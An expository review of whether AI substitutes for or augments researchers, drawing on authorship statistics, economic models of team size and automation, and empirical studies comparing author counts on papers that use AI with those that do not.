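# Whether AI Saves Labour or Augments It in Scientific Research

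## Research teams, authorship and the tools in question

Most scientific papers now have several authors, and artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to do some of the work they used to divide among themselves. The effect on the size of research teams is unclear. AI may let fewer people finish a given project, but it may also make research so much cheaper that the same people attempt more of it and take on collaborators they had no use for before.

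A biology lab of six might publish one paper a year, with one member spending that year outlining cells in microscope images. If the lab then gets a program that outlines them overnight, its next paper could have five authors, or the lab could run two projects.

### Saving labour and augmenting it

A labour-saving technology reduces the human work needed for a given research output. For example, a paper that used to take six researchers a year each might now take five person-years in total. A labour-augmenting technology lets each researcher produce more, whether or not the number of researchers changes. At five person-years a paper, the same six people can write six papers in the time they used to need for five. Both descriptions fit the same program. The difference is what the lab does with the year it gains, which depends on money and ideas that the software does not supply.

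Substitution and complementarity describe a tool's effect on a particular person. Substitution occurs when AI does a task that a team member would otherwise have done, as the program does when it outlines cells. Complementarity occurs when AI makes it more valuable to add someone to the team, such as an expert who can run the program or check it. The same tool can easily replace part of one colleague's job and make another colleague worth hiring.

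A paper's author count is weak evidence of how AI affected a lab's staff. The lab might let the image analyst's contract lapse and publish with five authors. It would also publish with five if it moved the analyst to a second project, and a reader of the paper could not tell which had happened. The analyst might stay on to catch the program's mistakes, which would keep the count at six. Or the lab, now able to photograph a hundred times as many cells, might need a statistician as well and publish with seven.

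Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, describes two predictions for science as a whole. On the "acceleration" view, AI makes papers easier to produce and author lists grow. On the "substitution" view, researchers give AI the tasks they used to give co-authors, and more of them publish alone. Matsui points out that the average number of authors can rise under both, because a few more people working alone barely change it.

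### The growth of teams

Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, found that single authorship was by far the most common arrangement in 1900 in nearly all of the 27 broad fields in the research index Scopus. Coauthorship was already more common in chemistry than in most fields. According to *Team size matters* (2014), a third of chemistry papers had more than one author in 1900, and 70% did by the end of the Second World War. By 2020, most broad fields averaged at least four authors per article, with immunology and microbiology averaging six and the arts and humanities fewer than two. Thelwall and Maflahi also divided the literature into 332 narrow fields and found an increase in all of them.

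Thelwall and Maflahi review an earlier count of some 20 million articles. It measured team size by the number of credited authors per paper, which rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000 in science and engineering. About half of social science articles still had a single author in 2000.

The US National Library of Medicine's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation* gives the average number of authors on papers in PubMed, its database for medicine and biology, as 1.89 before 1975, 4.11 in 2000–2004 and 6.38 in 2020–2023. The library listed at most ten authors per paper from late 1983 and at most 25 from 1996 until it dropped the limit in 2000, so the averages for those years are probably a little low, but the overall growth is too large for that to matter much. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025), which covers 17 million papers, reports a rise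 in all 23 fields examined. In computer science, the average rose from 2.6 authors in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024.

*Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the mean number of authors per paper nearly doubled between 1991 and 2024, from four to around eight, while the median rose from three to five. The mean overstates the change in the typical paper because a few papers have very long author lists (one PubMed record has 5,154 names).

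As teams grew, the share of papers with one author shrank. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, tracked this share on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, but has since begun to rise. In OpenAlex, an open database that covers many more disciplines, it fell from 39.3% to 20.9% over the same years.

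The solo share of arXiv papers fell over the decade even though the number of solo papers rose from about 21,600 a year to about 26,600, because team papers grew much faster. Part of the fall is also a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a different mix of authors, fields or journals rather than by different behaviour. Computer scientists seldom publish alone, and their share of arXiv has grown. Alsudais calculated what the solo share would have been had each field kept its 2015 share of papers, and found that about 62% of the fall between 2015 and 2025 happened within fields, while the other 38% came from the growth of fields where solo work is rare.

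Fields differ so much that any single figure for "science" is suspect. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) report in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* that by the 2010s, single authors wrote half of the papers in sociology, 26% in economics and 7% in computer science.

### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for this growth bears directly on AI. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the observation that each generation has to learn its way to the frontier of a subject. The more its predecessors discovered, the longer this takes. A person can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a smaller part of the subject, which means relying on other people for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin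 to turn the design into a working chip because neither of them really knew how.

Jones tested the idea on US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, with increases in each of 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones reads as a sign of narrower expertise. Jones then compared fields, using the size of the tree of earlier patents behind each new one as a measure of how much knowledge it rested on. Fields with larger trees had larger teams and narrower specialists, but inventors in those fields were no older when they started. Jones argues that people choose careers partly by expected income and will not study for extra years in one field if another pays as well for less study,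 so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams.

The age data are the weakest part of the evidence. Jones could match only about 55,000 inventors to birth dates, using a public website, and those inventors were not a random sample. The results on team size do not depend on the age data.

Other causes certainly contributed. Thelwall and Maflahi list the rising cost of research after the Second World War, cheaper travel, the internet, and funding programmes that encourage or require collaboration. Expensive equipment cannot fully explain the growth in co-authorship, because mathematicians need very little of it, yet the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% in the 1955–2000 count. The trend towards combining disciplines cannot fully explain it either, since Cunningham and colleagues found that author numbers had risen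 since 1990 in all five computing journals they studied, only some of which were multidisciplinary.

Jones's argument implies that AI could make research teams smaller or larger, depending on how long the tools take to learn. If a program lets a biologist do a competent statistical analysis without years of training in statistics, it lightens the burden of knowledge, and the biologist needs fewer colleagues. But if the program itself takes years to master, it adds another specialism, and the team needs someone who has mastered it.

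### What an author list leaves out

Almost all the long-run evidence on team size comes from counting the names on papers, because papers list authors but not the hours they worked. These counts overstate the size of some teams and understate the size of others.

Author lists leave out some people who did the work and include others who did little. A technician who kept the microscopes running may appear only in the acknowledgements or not at all. Gift authorship is the practice of naming someone who made no real contribution, often a senior colleague, or a junior one whose career could use the help. Cunningham and colleagues tried to gauge it by dividing each paper equally among its authors, so a four-author paper counts as a quarter for each, and adding up each person's fractions for the year. The total per author fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, even though authors were putting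 their names on more papers. The researchers suspect that gift authorship is part of the reason.

The inference is loose. Each paper's fractions add up to one, so the average per author is the number of papers divided by the number of people who published, and it falls whenever the number of people grows faster than the number of papers. Gift authorship would lower the average. So would the time that large teams lose to coordination, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The burden of knowledge would too, since Jones's theory predicts that each person achieves less as a subject deepens.

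Rules for authorship also differ. Cunningham and colleagues describe a strict standard under which an author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft the paper, approved the published version and accepted accountability for all of it. A more generous lab might list anyone who filled a single role on CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles that includes software and formal analysis. The program saves the lab of six the same year of work under either standard, but it shortens the author list only under the generous one, because the image analyst wrote nothing and would never have been an author under the strict one.

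Author order is a further complication because customs differ by field. Computer scientists usually put the main contributor first and the supervisor last, while economists typically list authors alphabetically, as Pei and colleagues note. A name that disappears from the middle of a computer science author list therefore hints at whose work the software took over, but its position in an alphabetical economics list gives no such hint. Very long lists can hide the change altogether. More than 3,500 people signed one paper on gravitational waves, and a tool that saved the work of fifty of them would barely shorten the list. Single-author papers can mislead too. Alsudais found that in any given year between 1.3% and 2.7% of arXiv's "single authors" were really collaborations or people writing on behalf of one.

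AI is never listed as an author because, under the strict standard of authorship, an author must be able to answer for errors, and a program cannot. Matsui, citing ground rules that the journal *Nature* published in 2023, observes that scientific labour is moving from people who were not listed to machines that cannot be. Author counts therefore include people but not the software that replaces them. The count falls by one when software replaces a co-author and rises by one when software creates a need for an expert. But if a lab keeps a replaced analyst on the paper out of courtesy, the count does not show the saving at all.

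### Four kinds of tool

"AI" covers programs that take over very different parts of a research project. Language models are built with deep learning, which is a branch of machine learning, but the three require different things of their users.

| Kind of tool | Work it takes over | Work it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional machine learning | Sorting and predicting from measurements | Choosing the measurements, taking them, fitting the model |
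| Deep learning | Finding patterns in raw images, signals or sequences | Supplying examples, training the network, checking it |
| Language models | Drafting, coding, routine statistics | Choosing the question, checking the output, bench work |
| AI agents | Long chains of such tasks | Direction, judgement, most bench work |

Conventional machine learning means statistical methods that learn a rule from examples. For example, someone in the lab measures the area and brightness of each cell, and the program learns which combinations go with disease. The lab still has to do the measuring and still needs someone who understands the method.

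Deep learning uses neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable connections, which learn for themselves what to look for in a raw image. Such tools put the image analyst's job in question. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, also uses deep learning. Each network does one task, often extremely well. A lab that wants to build its own needs data, computing power and someone with the skill to train it, who is often a new collaborator.

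A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, code and answer questions. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let anyone use one by typing a request. Matsui lists writing, data preparation and statistical analysis among the tasks that co-authors traditionally divided and that these models now often do. Nearly everyone in the lab of six does some of these tasks, but hardly anyone does only these, so a language model saves hours in several jobs and need not eliminate any of them. Using one also doesn't require a specialist on the team, which removes one reason to add a co-author.

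An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Alsudais quotes a description of "vibe researching", in which a person supplies direction and critical evaluation while agents search the literature, implement experiments, analyse the data and prepare the manuscript. The agents' tasks are most of what the junior members of a computational team do, but a lab that grows cells still needs people to grow them.

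The date of a study matters. Researchers who used AI in 2015 were using machine learning or deep learning, which usually meant working with an expert, so findings about the size of their teams don't necessarily apply to a scientist using a chatbot.

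## When a tool shrinks a team and when it enlarges one

Economists' formal definition of labour-augmenting technology does not imply that demand for labour will rise. They write a lab's output as a function of its labour, L, and its capital, K, which covers equipment and computing. A technology is labour-augmenting if it has the same effect as multiplying L by some factor A. When A doubles, ten people do the work that twenty did before.

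Whether the lab then wants more people or fewer depends on how easily people and equipment can stand in for each other. A common way to express this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The exponent ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how far the lab shifts between people and equipment when their relative price changes. Suppose a year of a researcher's time costs w and a unit of equipment costs v. The lab keeps its costs as low as possible when the last pound spent on people adds as much output as the last pound spent on equipment. Solving that condition for the ratio of people to equipment gives

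L/K = [(1 − a)/a]^σ × (v/w)^σ × A^(σ − 1)

A appears only in the last term. If σ is below one, A's exponent is negative, so a rise in A lowers the number of people the lab wants for each unit of equipment. With σ at 0.5, doubling A multiplies this ratio by about 0.71, so the lab wants about 29% fewer people per microscope. With σ at one, doubling A leaves the ratio unchanged, and with σ at two it doubles the ratio.

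In a lab whose microscopes already run day and night, making the image analysts twice as fast doesn't produce any more images, so half the analysts can keep up. So when σ is below one, a labour-augmenting technology can also be labour-saving, because each unit of output takes less human work. The lab may still hire if it finds money for five more microscopes, even though it wants fewer people for each. In a lab where people can stand in for equipment, for instance by getting more out of blurry images instead of buying a sharper microscope, faster analysts are better value, and the lab shifts its spending towards them.

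Deep learning seems to make research more capital-intensive. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used 151 models built for two standard computer vision tasks between 2012 and 2021 to estimate how much progress depended on computing and how much on the team's skills. They concluded that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. People would account for a smaller share of the spending, but each scientist would produce more because they would have more computing to work with. The sample is narrow, since it covers only researchers who were building AI systems. A biology lab that downloads a finished program buys far less computing.

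### Counting the researchers

The number of people in a field follows from three quantities that can be counted from publication records:

researchers = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per researcher

Papers per researcher is the average number of papers that carry a researcher's name over the same period. Multiplying the number of papers by authors per paper gives the total number of names on all the author lists, and dividing that total by papers per researcher gives the number of researchers.

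If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with five authors each, it has 5,000 authorships. If each researcher appears on an average of 2.5 papers, the field has 2,000 researchers. If, after AI arrives, the field publishes 1,500 papers with four authors each and researchers average three papers, it has 6,000 authorships and still 2,000 researchers. The average team has shrunk by a fifth, but the field employs as many people as before.

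The extra 500 papers saved those jobs. With the same smaller teams and busier researchers but still only 1,000 papers, the field would have needed only 1,333 people. Jobs can be lost even when teams grow. A field with 1,000 papers, six authors per paper and four papers per researcher has 1,500 people, a quarter fewer than it started with.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why any of the three quantities changed. It also assumes that every author gets full credit for every paper. Counted that way, output per person in the first example rises by a fifth, from 2.5 papers to 3. If authors share the credit, it rises by half, from 0.5 to 0.75. Two studies of the same field could therefore report very different productivity gains just because they assign credit differently.

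### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Economists often divide work into tasks because a production function with a single kind of labour doesn't show what happens within a job. In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, Autor (2024) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output and a skill as a worker's expertise in performing tasks. A machine can take over a task while the worker does the rest of the job.

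Much of the work on AI builds on Daron Acemoğlu and Pascual Restrepo's version of this approach. In their framework, automation has a displacement effect, in which machines take over some tasks and each unit of output needs less human work. It also has a productivity effect, in which people buy more of the output because it is cheaper, and this creates more work in the tasks that machines cannot do. In research this is largely a scale effect, because a lab whose papers cost less can write more of them or attempt bigger ones. Over time, new tasks may also appear in which people have the advantage, bringing back some human work.

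The lab of six from the earlier example shows how the displacement and scale effects compare. The program cuts the labour for a paper from six person-years to five and costs as much as a tenth of a person-year, so a paper now costs the equivalent of 5.1 person-years, or 15% less. The lab has to publish 20% more to keep all six people busy. On an unchanged grant it can publish about 18% more, which employs 5.9 people, because roughly a tenth of a salary now goes to the program. If cheaper papers attract more funding, the lab keeps everyone and may hire. If it has no more questions worth a paper, it needs only five people.

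New tasks are harder to measure. Someone has to catch the program's mistakes, but if that takes an afternoon a month, it does not make up for the year of outlining cells that the program replaced. Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, describe two possible courses for AI in the wider economy, either more automation without enough new work to offset it or new tasks that complement workers with many kinds of skill. They argue that the technology industry's ambition to match people at every mental task favours automation.

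### A team that grows before it shrinks

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, puts displacement and scale into one model of a laboratory. The lab has a leader, who supplies judgment, and members, who carry out the work, which the model calls execution. A project's output is

E^β × (Ct)^(1 − β)

where E is the execution that goes into the project, C is the quality of the leader's judgment and t is the share of the leader's attention that the project gets. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra execution adds when the leader's input is fixed. At β = 0.6, doubling the execution raises output by about 52%.

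A leader does best by giving each project attention in proportion to its execution. The lab's total output then depends only on its total execution, X, however many projects X is spread over. This matters for testing the model on author lists, because the model determines how many people a lab employs but not whether they write two papers with ten authors each or five with four.

Execution consists of many tasks. A share φ of them is irreducibly human, meaning that they need a person however good the software becomes; handling animals or cultures might be examples. AI takes over the remaining tasks one after another, the easy ones first. If a member costs q per task, AI costs p, and AI does a share s of all tasks, the cost of a unit of execution is

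c = q − (q − p)s

so it falls steadily as s rises. The lab chooses the amount of execution that maximises its output minus its costs:

X = C(β/c)^(1/(1 − β))

Team members do the work that AI does not, which comes to X(1 − s), where X is the total work and s is the share AI does. As AI improves, X grows and 1 − s shrinks, so the team grows or shrinks depending on which changes by the larger factor.

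Suppose β is 0.6 and AI does a task for a tenth of what a team member costs. Handing AI the first 1% of tasks cuts the cost of execution by 0.9%. With this β, the lab does 2.5% more execution for each 1% fall in cost, so it does about 2.25% more. People do 1% less of the work in each unit, so the lab needs about 1.25% more human work than before.

The balance reverses near full automation. Going from 98% to 99% automation halves the human share of each unit, but it lowers the cost by only about 8% and raises execution by about 22%, far too little to offset the halving. The table follows a lab with no irreducibly human tasks through the full range of automation. Every figure except the shares is relative to a lab without AI, and the last column shows a lab with the same β that cannot raise its spending.

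| Share of tasks AI does | Cost of a unit of execution | Execution | Members' work | Members' work on a fixed grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 | 4.8 | 0.71 |
| 92.6% (the peak) | 0.17 | 88 | 6.5 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 0.12 | 209 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 | 0 |

At 100%, the lab is one person directing machines. It does 316 times as much execution as before, but its output is only about 32 times as high because one leader has to divide their attention across all of it.

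Fourie gives the exact conditions for this rise and fall. Write r for the price of an AI task relative to a member's, so r is 0.1 here. The team grows at first only if r is less than β. If AI cost 70% as much as a member, the savings would be too small to pay for much extra work, and members' work would already be down by a quarter at 50% automation. If the team does grow, it peaks when the automated share reaches

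(β − r) / [β(1 − r)]

which is 0.5/0.54, or 92.6%, in this example. The team reaches that point only if the share of irreducibly human tasks is smaller than what remains, 7.4%.

If 30% of the tasks are irreducibly human, automation stops at 70%, so the lab climbs the same curve but never reaches the part where it falls. At 70%, the lab's execution has grown twelvefold, people do three-tenths of it, and members have 3.6 times as much work as they had without AI. The result is surprisingly sensitive to the last few tasks. If only 5% are irreducibly human, members' work peaks at 6.5 times its original level and then settles at 6.2, a small drop. Teams collapse only in fields where execution needs almost no people. By Fourie's rough measure, seven of thirty fields fall below the 7.4% line, among them algebra and theoretical computer science.

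The model implies that while AI is still weak, teams should grow faster in fields with less work that only humans can do, because AI lowers costs more there. The fields where people are easiest to replace would therefore be among the first to add them, so growing teams in computational work would not be evidence that jobs there are safe.

### Funding, prices and other conditions

To achieve the growth in the table, the lab spends almost fifteen times as much on execution at the peak as it did before AI. It can afford this in the model because each additional unit of output is worth as much to it as the last, as though a funder would pay for any amount of research at a constant price, which universities and research councils don't do.

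With a fixed grant (last column), members' work falls from the start, because money spent on AI can't be spent on paying members. But it falls slowly as long as AI is cheap. With half of the tasks automated, the lab has lost only 9% of its human work. Most labs are probably somewhere between the two columns, depending on whether funders respond to cheaper research by buying more of it.

Fourie notes that the model also assumes constant prices for members and AI. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the peak moves closer to full automation, and teams in any field with some work that only humans can do eventually grow without peaking. A sharp enough fall in price can make team size change direction more than once. The single peak also depends on the production function and on costs that add up task by task. Holding the price of members constant is generous, because if every lab in a field wanted six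 times as many members, labs would have to pay them more, and training them takes years.

No one has precisely measured β for research labs. Fourie treats values from 0.4 to 0.8 as plausible, along with a relative price of AI from 5% to 20%. Depending on the values chosen from those ranges, teams start to shrink when AI does between 62.5% and 98.7% of the tasks. Team size depends on the share of tasks AI actually does in labs, so if researchers stop at 85% because they don't trust AI with the rest, a lab with a peak at 92.6% grows and never starts to shrink. Fourie also uses the model to forecast when the peak will come, which requires further assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads.

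*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) leaves out any scale effect and calculates the team size that would finish a fixed amount of work soonest. A larger team divides the work further but spends more time coordinating, so the best size is the square root of the ratio of total human work to the coordination time each member adds. In its example, the best team has 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that cut the human work to a tenth.

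Coordination accounts for part of that drop. The model assumes that faster agents create more to coordinate, so the coordination burden per member triples. If it had stayed the same, the best team would have had about 32 people. Total human effort falls to a tenth either way. The model is reasonable for a project of fixed size, such as sequencing a set number of samples, but it does not cover what people do with the time they save.

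### Judgment as the remaining human work

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) instead treats AI mainly as an aid to search. Scientific problems involve enormous numbers of possible combinations; twenty ideas can combine in more than a million ways. AI predicts which combinations are worth trying, and people supply judgment, such as deciding what matters, guessing at causes and weighing conflicting aims.

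The model divides research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In the search for a drug, the question might be how to block a malfunctioning protein, and the idea might be a class of small molecules that could do it. The designs would then be particular molecules, and the test would measure whether they bind. The model multiplies the productivities of the four stages to get overall scientific productivity, so if any one of them is close to zero, the total is too.

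AI does not speed up every stage of research equally, and this affects teams. GNoME, an AI system for materials research, predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable. No lab can make and test 380,000 materials, so a chemist who can tell which ones are worth making and testing is more valuable than before. This complementarity could easily lead to a larger team. Multiplying the productivity of each stage to estimate output, if anything, overstates AI's benefit here. It implies that a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold even if testing gets no faster, whereas a lab with one furnace would just accumulate a longer list of untested materials.

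Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that human judgment will stay necessary. They expect it to remain hard for AI for about ten years but do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. The assumption looks safer in fields with expensive experiments than in mathematics, where Fourie notes that AI systems have fully resolved dozens of open problems.

Even if research continues to need human judgment, that does not determine the size of a team. Fourie's model also keeps human judgment but places all of it in the leader, so only the leader remains in a fully automated lab. Teams survive in the long run only if the other members' work needs people too. The disagreement is therefore about how judgment is distributed. Automating a postdoc's routine tasks leaves the postdoc with a job if running an experiment means constantly deciding which results to trust, but it may not if the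 supervisor makes all such decisions.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, add a model in which AI replaces no one directly. Some scientists, the experts, know how to use AI, and the rest, called ordinary scientists, do not. As AI improves, it becomes useful for more tasks, and the experts take over tasks that ordinary scientists used to do. The experts gain, but the ordinary scientists lose work, and the general rise in productivity makes up for only part of their loss. When more scientists are experts, the total gain is larger and the gap in pay between the two groups is smaller.

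In a lab, this would mean the image analyst loses the work to a colleague who can run the program, though the author list might not get any shorter. A second model in the same paper covers who can take part in which tasks once everyone has AI.

### Organisations that include agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms that have much in common with research groups. Less knowledgeable people, the workers, try to solve problems and bring the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable person, the solver. Each request uses a fraction h of the solver's time. If workers can handle a share z of problems on their own, one solver can support 1/[h(1 − z)] of them. If h is one half, one solver can support four workers who can solve half of their problems, or ten who can solve 80%. A supervisor can therefore take on more students when the students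 can solve more problems on their own.

AI enters as a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge and can act as workers or solvers. The effect depends on whether the agents know as much as pre-AI workers, which the paper calls basic AI, or as much as pre-AI solvers, which it calls advanced AI.

Basic AI makes routine work cheap. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI agents, and some of the better human workers become solvers. The least knowledgeable people remain workers and now get help from weaker solvers. Organisations become smaller and less productive on average, though total output rises. Advanced AI makes expert help cheap. The least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI, some of the weaker solvers return to routine work, and each remaining solver can support more workers.

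In Ide and Talamàs's illustration of the formula, h is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1. Without AI, the most knowledgeable solver supports about 8.5 people. With basic AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, the same solver supports about 3.5 agents. With advanced AI that can solve 85%, the solver supports about 13.

This sequence is the reverse of Fourie's, in which teams grow under weak AI and shrink under strong AI. The two papers are compatible because Fourie counts the human members of a lab that expands whenever work gets cheaper, while Ide and Talamàs count the workers, human or artificial, that each solver supports. That number is limited by the time the solver has to answer questions. A professor who used to supervise eight students and now supervises thirteen agents runs a larger organisation, but the professor's paper may well have a single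 author.

Two other assumptions matter for research. The model assumes that there are always more problems than people and agents can handle, a scale effect that lets everyone who loses one role find another. When Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption and let computing power exceed the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The model also defines "basic" and "advanced" AI relative to the people around it, so the same system can be basic in an economy with many highly educated people and advanced in one with few. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that knows less statistics than anyone in a biostatistics group might know more than anyone in a small ecology lab, and the two groups could reorganise in opposite directions after adopting it.

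### Four things to observe

These models make different predictions, but the same quantities would have to change in each. The table uses those quantities to distinguish substitution from augmentation in the lab of six. Before the program arrived, the lab published one paper a year, signed by all six members.

| What the lab does | Authors per paper | Papers per researcher | Researchers | Change in who does what |
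|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the analyst go | 5 | 1 | 5 | Nobody outlines cells |
| Keeps everyone and runs two overlapping projects | 4 | 1.33 | 6 | The analyst works on other tasks |
| Keeps everyone and hires a statistician | 7 | 1 | 7 | The statistician handles the larger data set |
| Replaces the analyst with someone who can run the program | 6 | 1 | 6 | A new person does a new task |

Authors per paper falls in the top two rows and does not change in the last, yet it is the easiest of the four to measure and the one most studies report. Because teams have been growing for decades, studies must also compare team size with what it would have been without the tool. If a field's average stays at five authors when it would otherwise have risen to 5.5, that counts as a reduction.

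Papers per researcher distinguishes the lab that expanded from the lab that let someone go, provided that every author gets full credit for each paper. If authors share credit, output per person also rises in the lab that let someone go, from a sixth of a paper to a fifth, because five people divide the paper instead of six. Even with full credit, the measure can overstate the effect of AI. Researchers who published a lot before AI may be quicker to adopt it, and a comparison of users with non-users would then attribute to the software a difference that already existed.

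Whether AI has cost jobs depends on the total number of researchers across a whole field. The dismissed analyst might join another lab that is expanding, in which case AI has replaced labour in one lab but not in the field as a whole. The hired statistician might have come from a lab that closed. The number of researchers also responds slowly to AI and is affected by much else. Doctoral programmes admit students years before they publish, and governments change research budgets for reasons unrelated to AI. Fourie adds that fellowships can keep people in labs that would no longer choose to pay for them.

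The division of tasks is the most direct evidence of substitution, because it shows whether people have stopped doing the work that AI can do and whether they now do other work instead. It is also the only one of the four that detects the change in the last row, where the lab has the same number of authors, papers and researchers as before but the analyst has lost their job. Measuring it requires contribution statements or internal lab records, and a statement that credits someone with "software" or "formal analysis" does not show how many hours that person worked or how much of the task a machine did.

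## The average number of authors on papers that use AI

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether papers that use AI have more authors than papers that do not. The largest study found fewer authors on AI papers, while a study that compared papers by the same scientists found more. Grant applicants who plan to use AI propose larger teams, yet papers with signs of language model use in their text have slightly fewer authors than similar papers without them.

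### Forty-one million papers

The largest comparison is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). The version that *Nature* accepted in November 2025 covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

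There were too many papers to read, so Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify those that use AI. They started with BERT, a language model that predates ChatGPT, and trained it on the titles and abstracts of papers that use AI and papers that do not. In the first round, the AI examples came from eight journals and conferences devoted to AI, such as *Machine Learning*. They then ran the classifier on the whole database and, for a second round, added examples from other journals and conferences whose papers averaged an AI probability above 80%. The finished classifier identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

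To test the classifier, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one, and they agreed almost perfectly. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 against their majority verdict. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of papers using AI that the classifier flags.

The score is limited evidence of accuracy because AI papers are so rare. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain about ten of them, too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the sample held more than its share of AI papers, the score is a poor guide to false alarms in the full database, where ordinary papers outnumber AI papers by more than a hundred to one. Wrongly flagging one ordinary paper in a thousand would add about 41,000 papers to the AI group, or 13% of its total. Such errors probably make the difference in team size look smaller than it is, because adding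 ordinary papers to the AI group brings the two averages closer together.

The classifier also uses only the title and abstract. If the lab of six published a study of diseased cells and mentioned its cell-outlining program only in one line of the methods, the classifier would almost certainly put the paper in the non-AI group. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such uses. Their AI papers are those where AI is prominent enough to appear in the title or abstract, so many everyday labour-saving uses end up in the comparison group.

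AI papers had 5.57 authors on average, 1.33 (19%) fewer than the 6.90 on other papers. Hao and colleagues also divided authors by seniority, counting scientists as junior until their first paper as last author and as established from then on, because the last author in these sciences is usually the project's leader. (By their estimate, only 1.6% of papers list authors alphabetically on purpose.) AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 on other papers, and 3.58 established authors, compared with 4.01. Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the difference in team size.

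Junior authors here are those who have never been listed last on a paper, whatever their age. A technician who has spent thirty years in the middle of author lists is still junior, while a doctoral student who publishes one paper alone becomes established, because a sole author also counts as the last author. The missing junior authors could be students, technicians or specialists like the image analyst.

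Hao and colleagues describe these differences as reductions, but they compared different papers, not the same teams before and after adopting AI. They also compared raw averages, which other differences between the two groups can distort. Timing probably hides part of the gap. AI papers cluster in recent years, when teams were larger, so on timing alone they should have more authors than the average paper since 1980.

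Differences in the type of research probably exaggerate the gap, because AI is most common in topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found that the correlation between a topic's use of AI and how often its papers mention data rose from 0.24 in the era of conventional machine learning to 0.43 in the most recent era. A group that trains a network on a public archive of scans doesn't need anyone to recruit patients or operate a scanner, so its author list would have been short with any other statistical method too. A few enormous collaborations could also widen the gap. If one non-AI paper in 10,000 had 3,000 authors, those papers would raise the non-AI average by 0.3.

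When Hao and colleagues studied output and citations, they matched AI users with non-users who had similar early careers. When they studied the range of topics, they compared papers from topics with similar amounts of data. They report no such adjustment for team size.

### The same scientist with and without AI

Comparing each scientist's AI papers with their other papers removes much of this problem. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, studied scientists outside computer science who published their first AI paper between 2012 and 2020, so the tools were machine learning and deep learning, not chatbots. They counted a paper as AI if its title or abstract contained any of 47 terms. This test is cruder than a trained classifier because it also catches papers that only mention a method.

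For each of 62,712 scientists, Bianchini and colleagues randomly drew one AI paper and one other paper from the year the scientist first used AI. They also paired 23,918 of the AI users with scientists who started in the same field in the same year but never published an AI paper. For each of these non-users, they took a paper from the same field and year as the AI user's first AI paper. The table gives average numbers of authors. Computer scientists are those who had published in a computer science journal, and the totals for the matched pairs are the sums of the averages for computer scientists and other authors.

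| Papers | Computer scientists | Other authors | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users' other papers, same year | 2.19 | 8.53 | 10.73 |
| AI users' AI papers, same year | 3.12 | 8.53 | 11.65 |
| Matched pairs: non-users' papers | 1.78 | 10.88 | 12.66 |
| Matched pairs: AI users' first AI papers | 3.00 | 8.40 | 11.40 |

In the first two rows, the same scientists had almost one more co-author when they used AI. The number of authors without a computer science background was the same, so the whole difference comes from computer scientists. The average number of co-authors who had already published an AI paper rose from 1.71 to 2.84. This looks like the simplest form of complementarity, in which scientists keep their usual collaborators and add someone who can run the method.

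The causation may partly run the other way, from large teams to AI use. Some of these scientists may count as AI adopters only because they joined a large project in which somebody else trained a neural network. Bianchini and colleagues stress that adopting AI is a choice and do not treat their estimates as causal.

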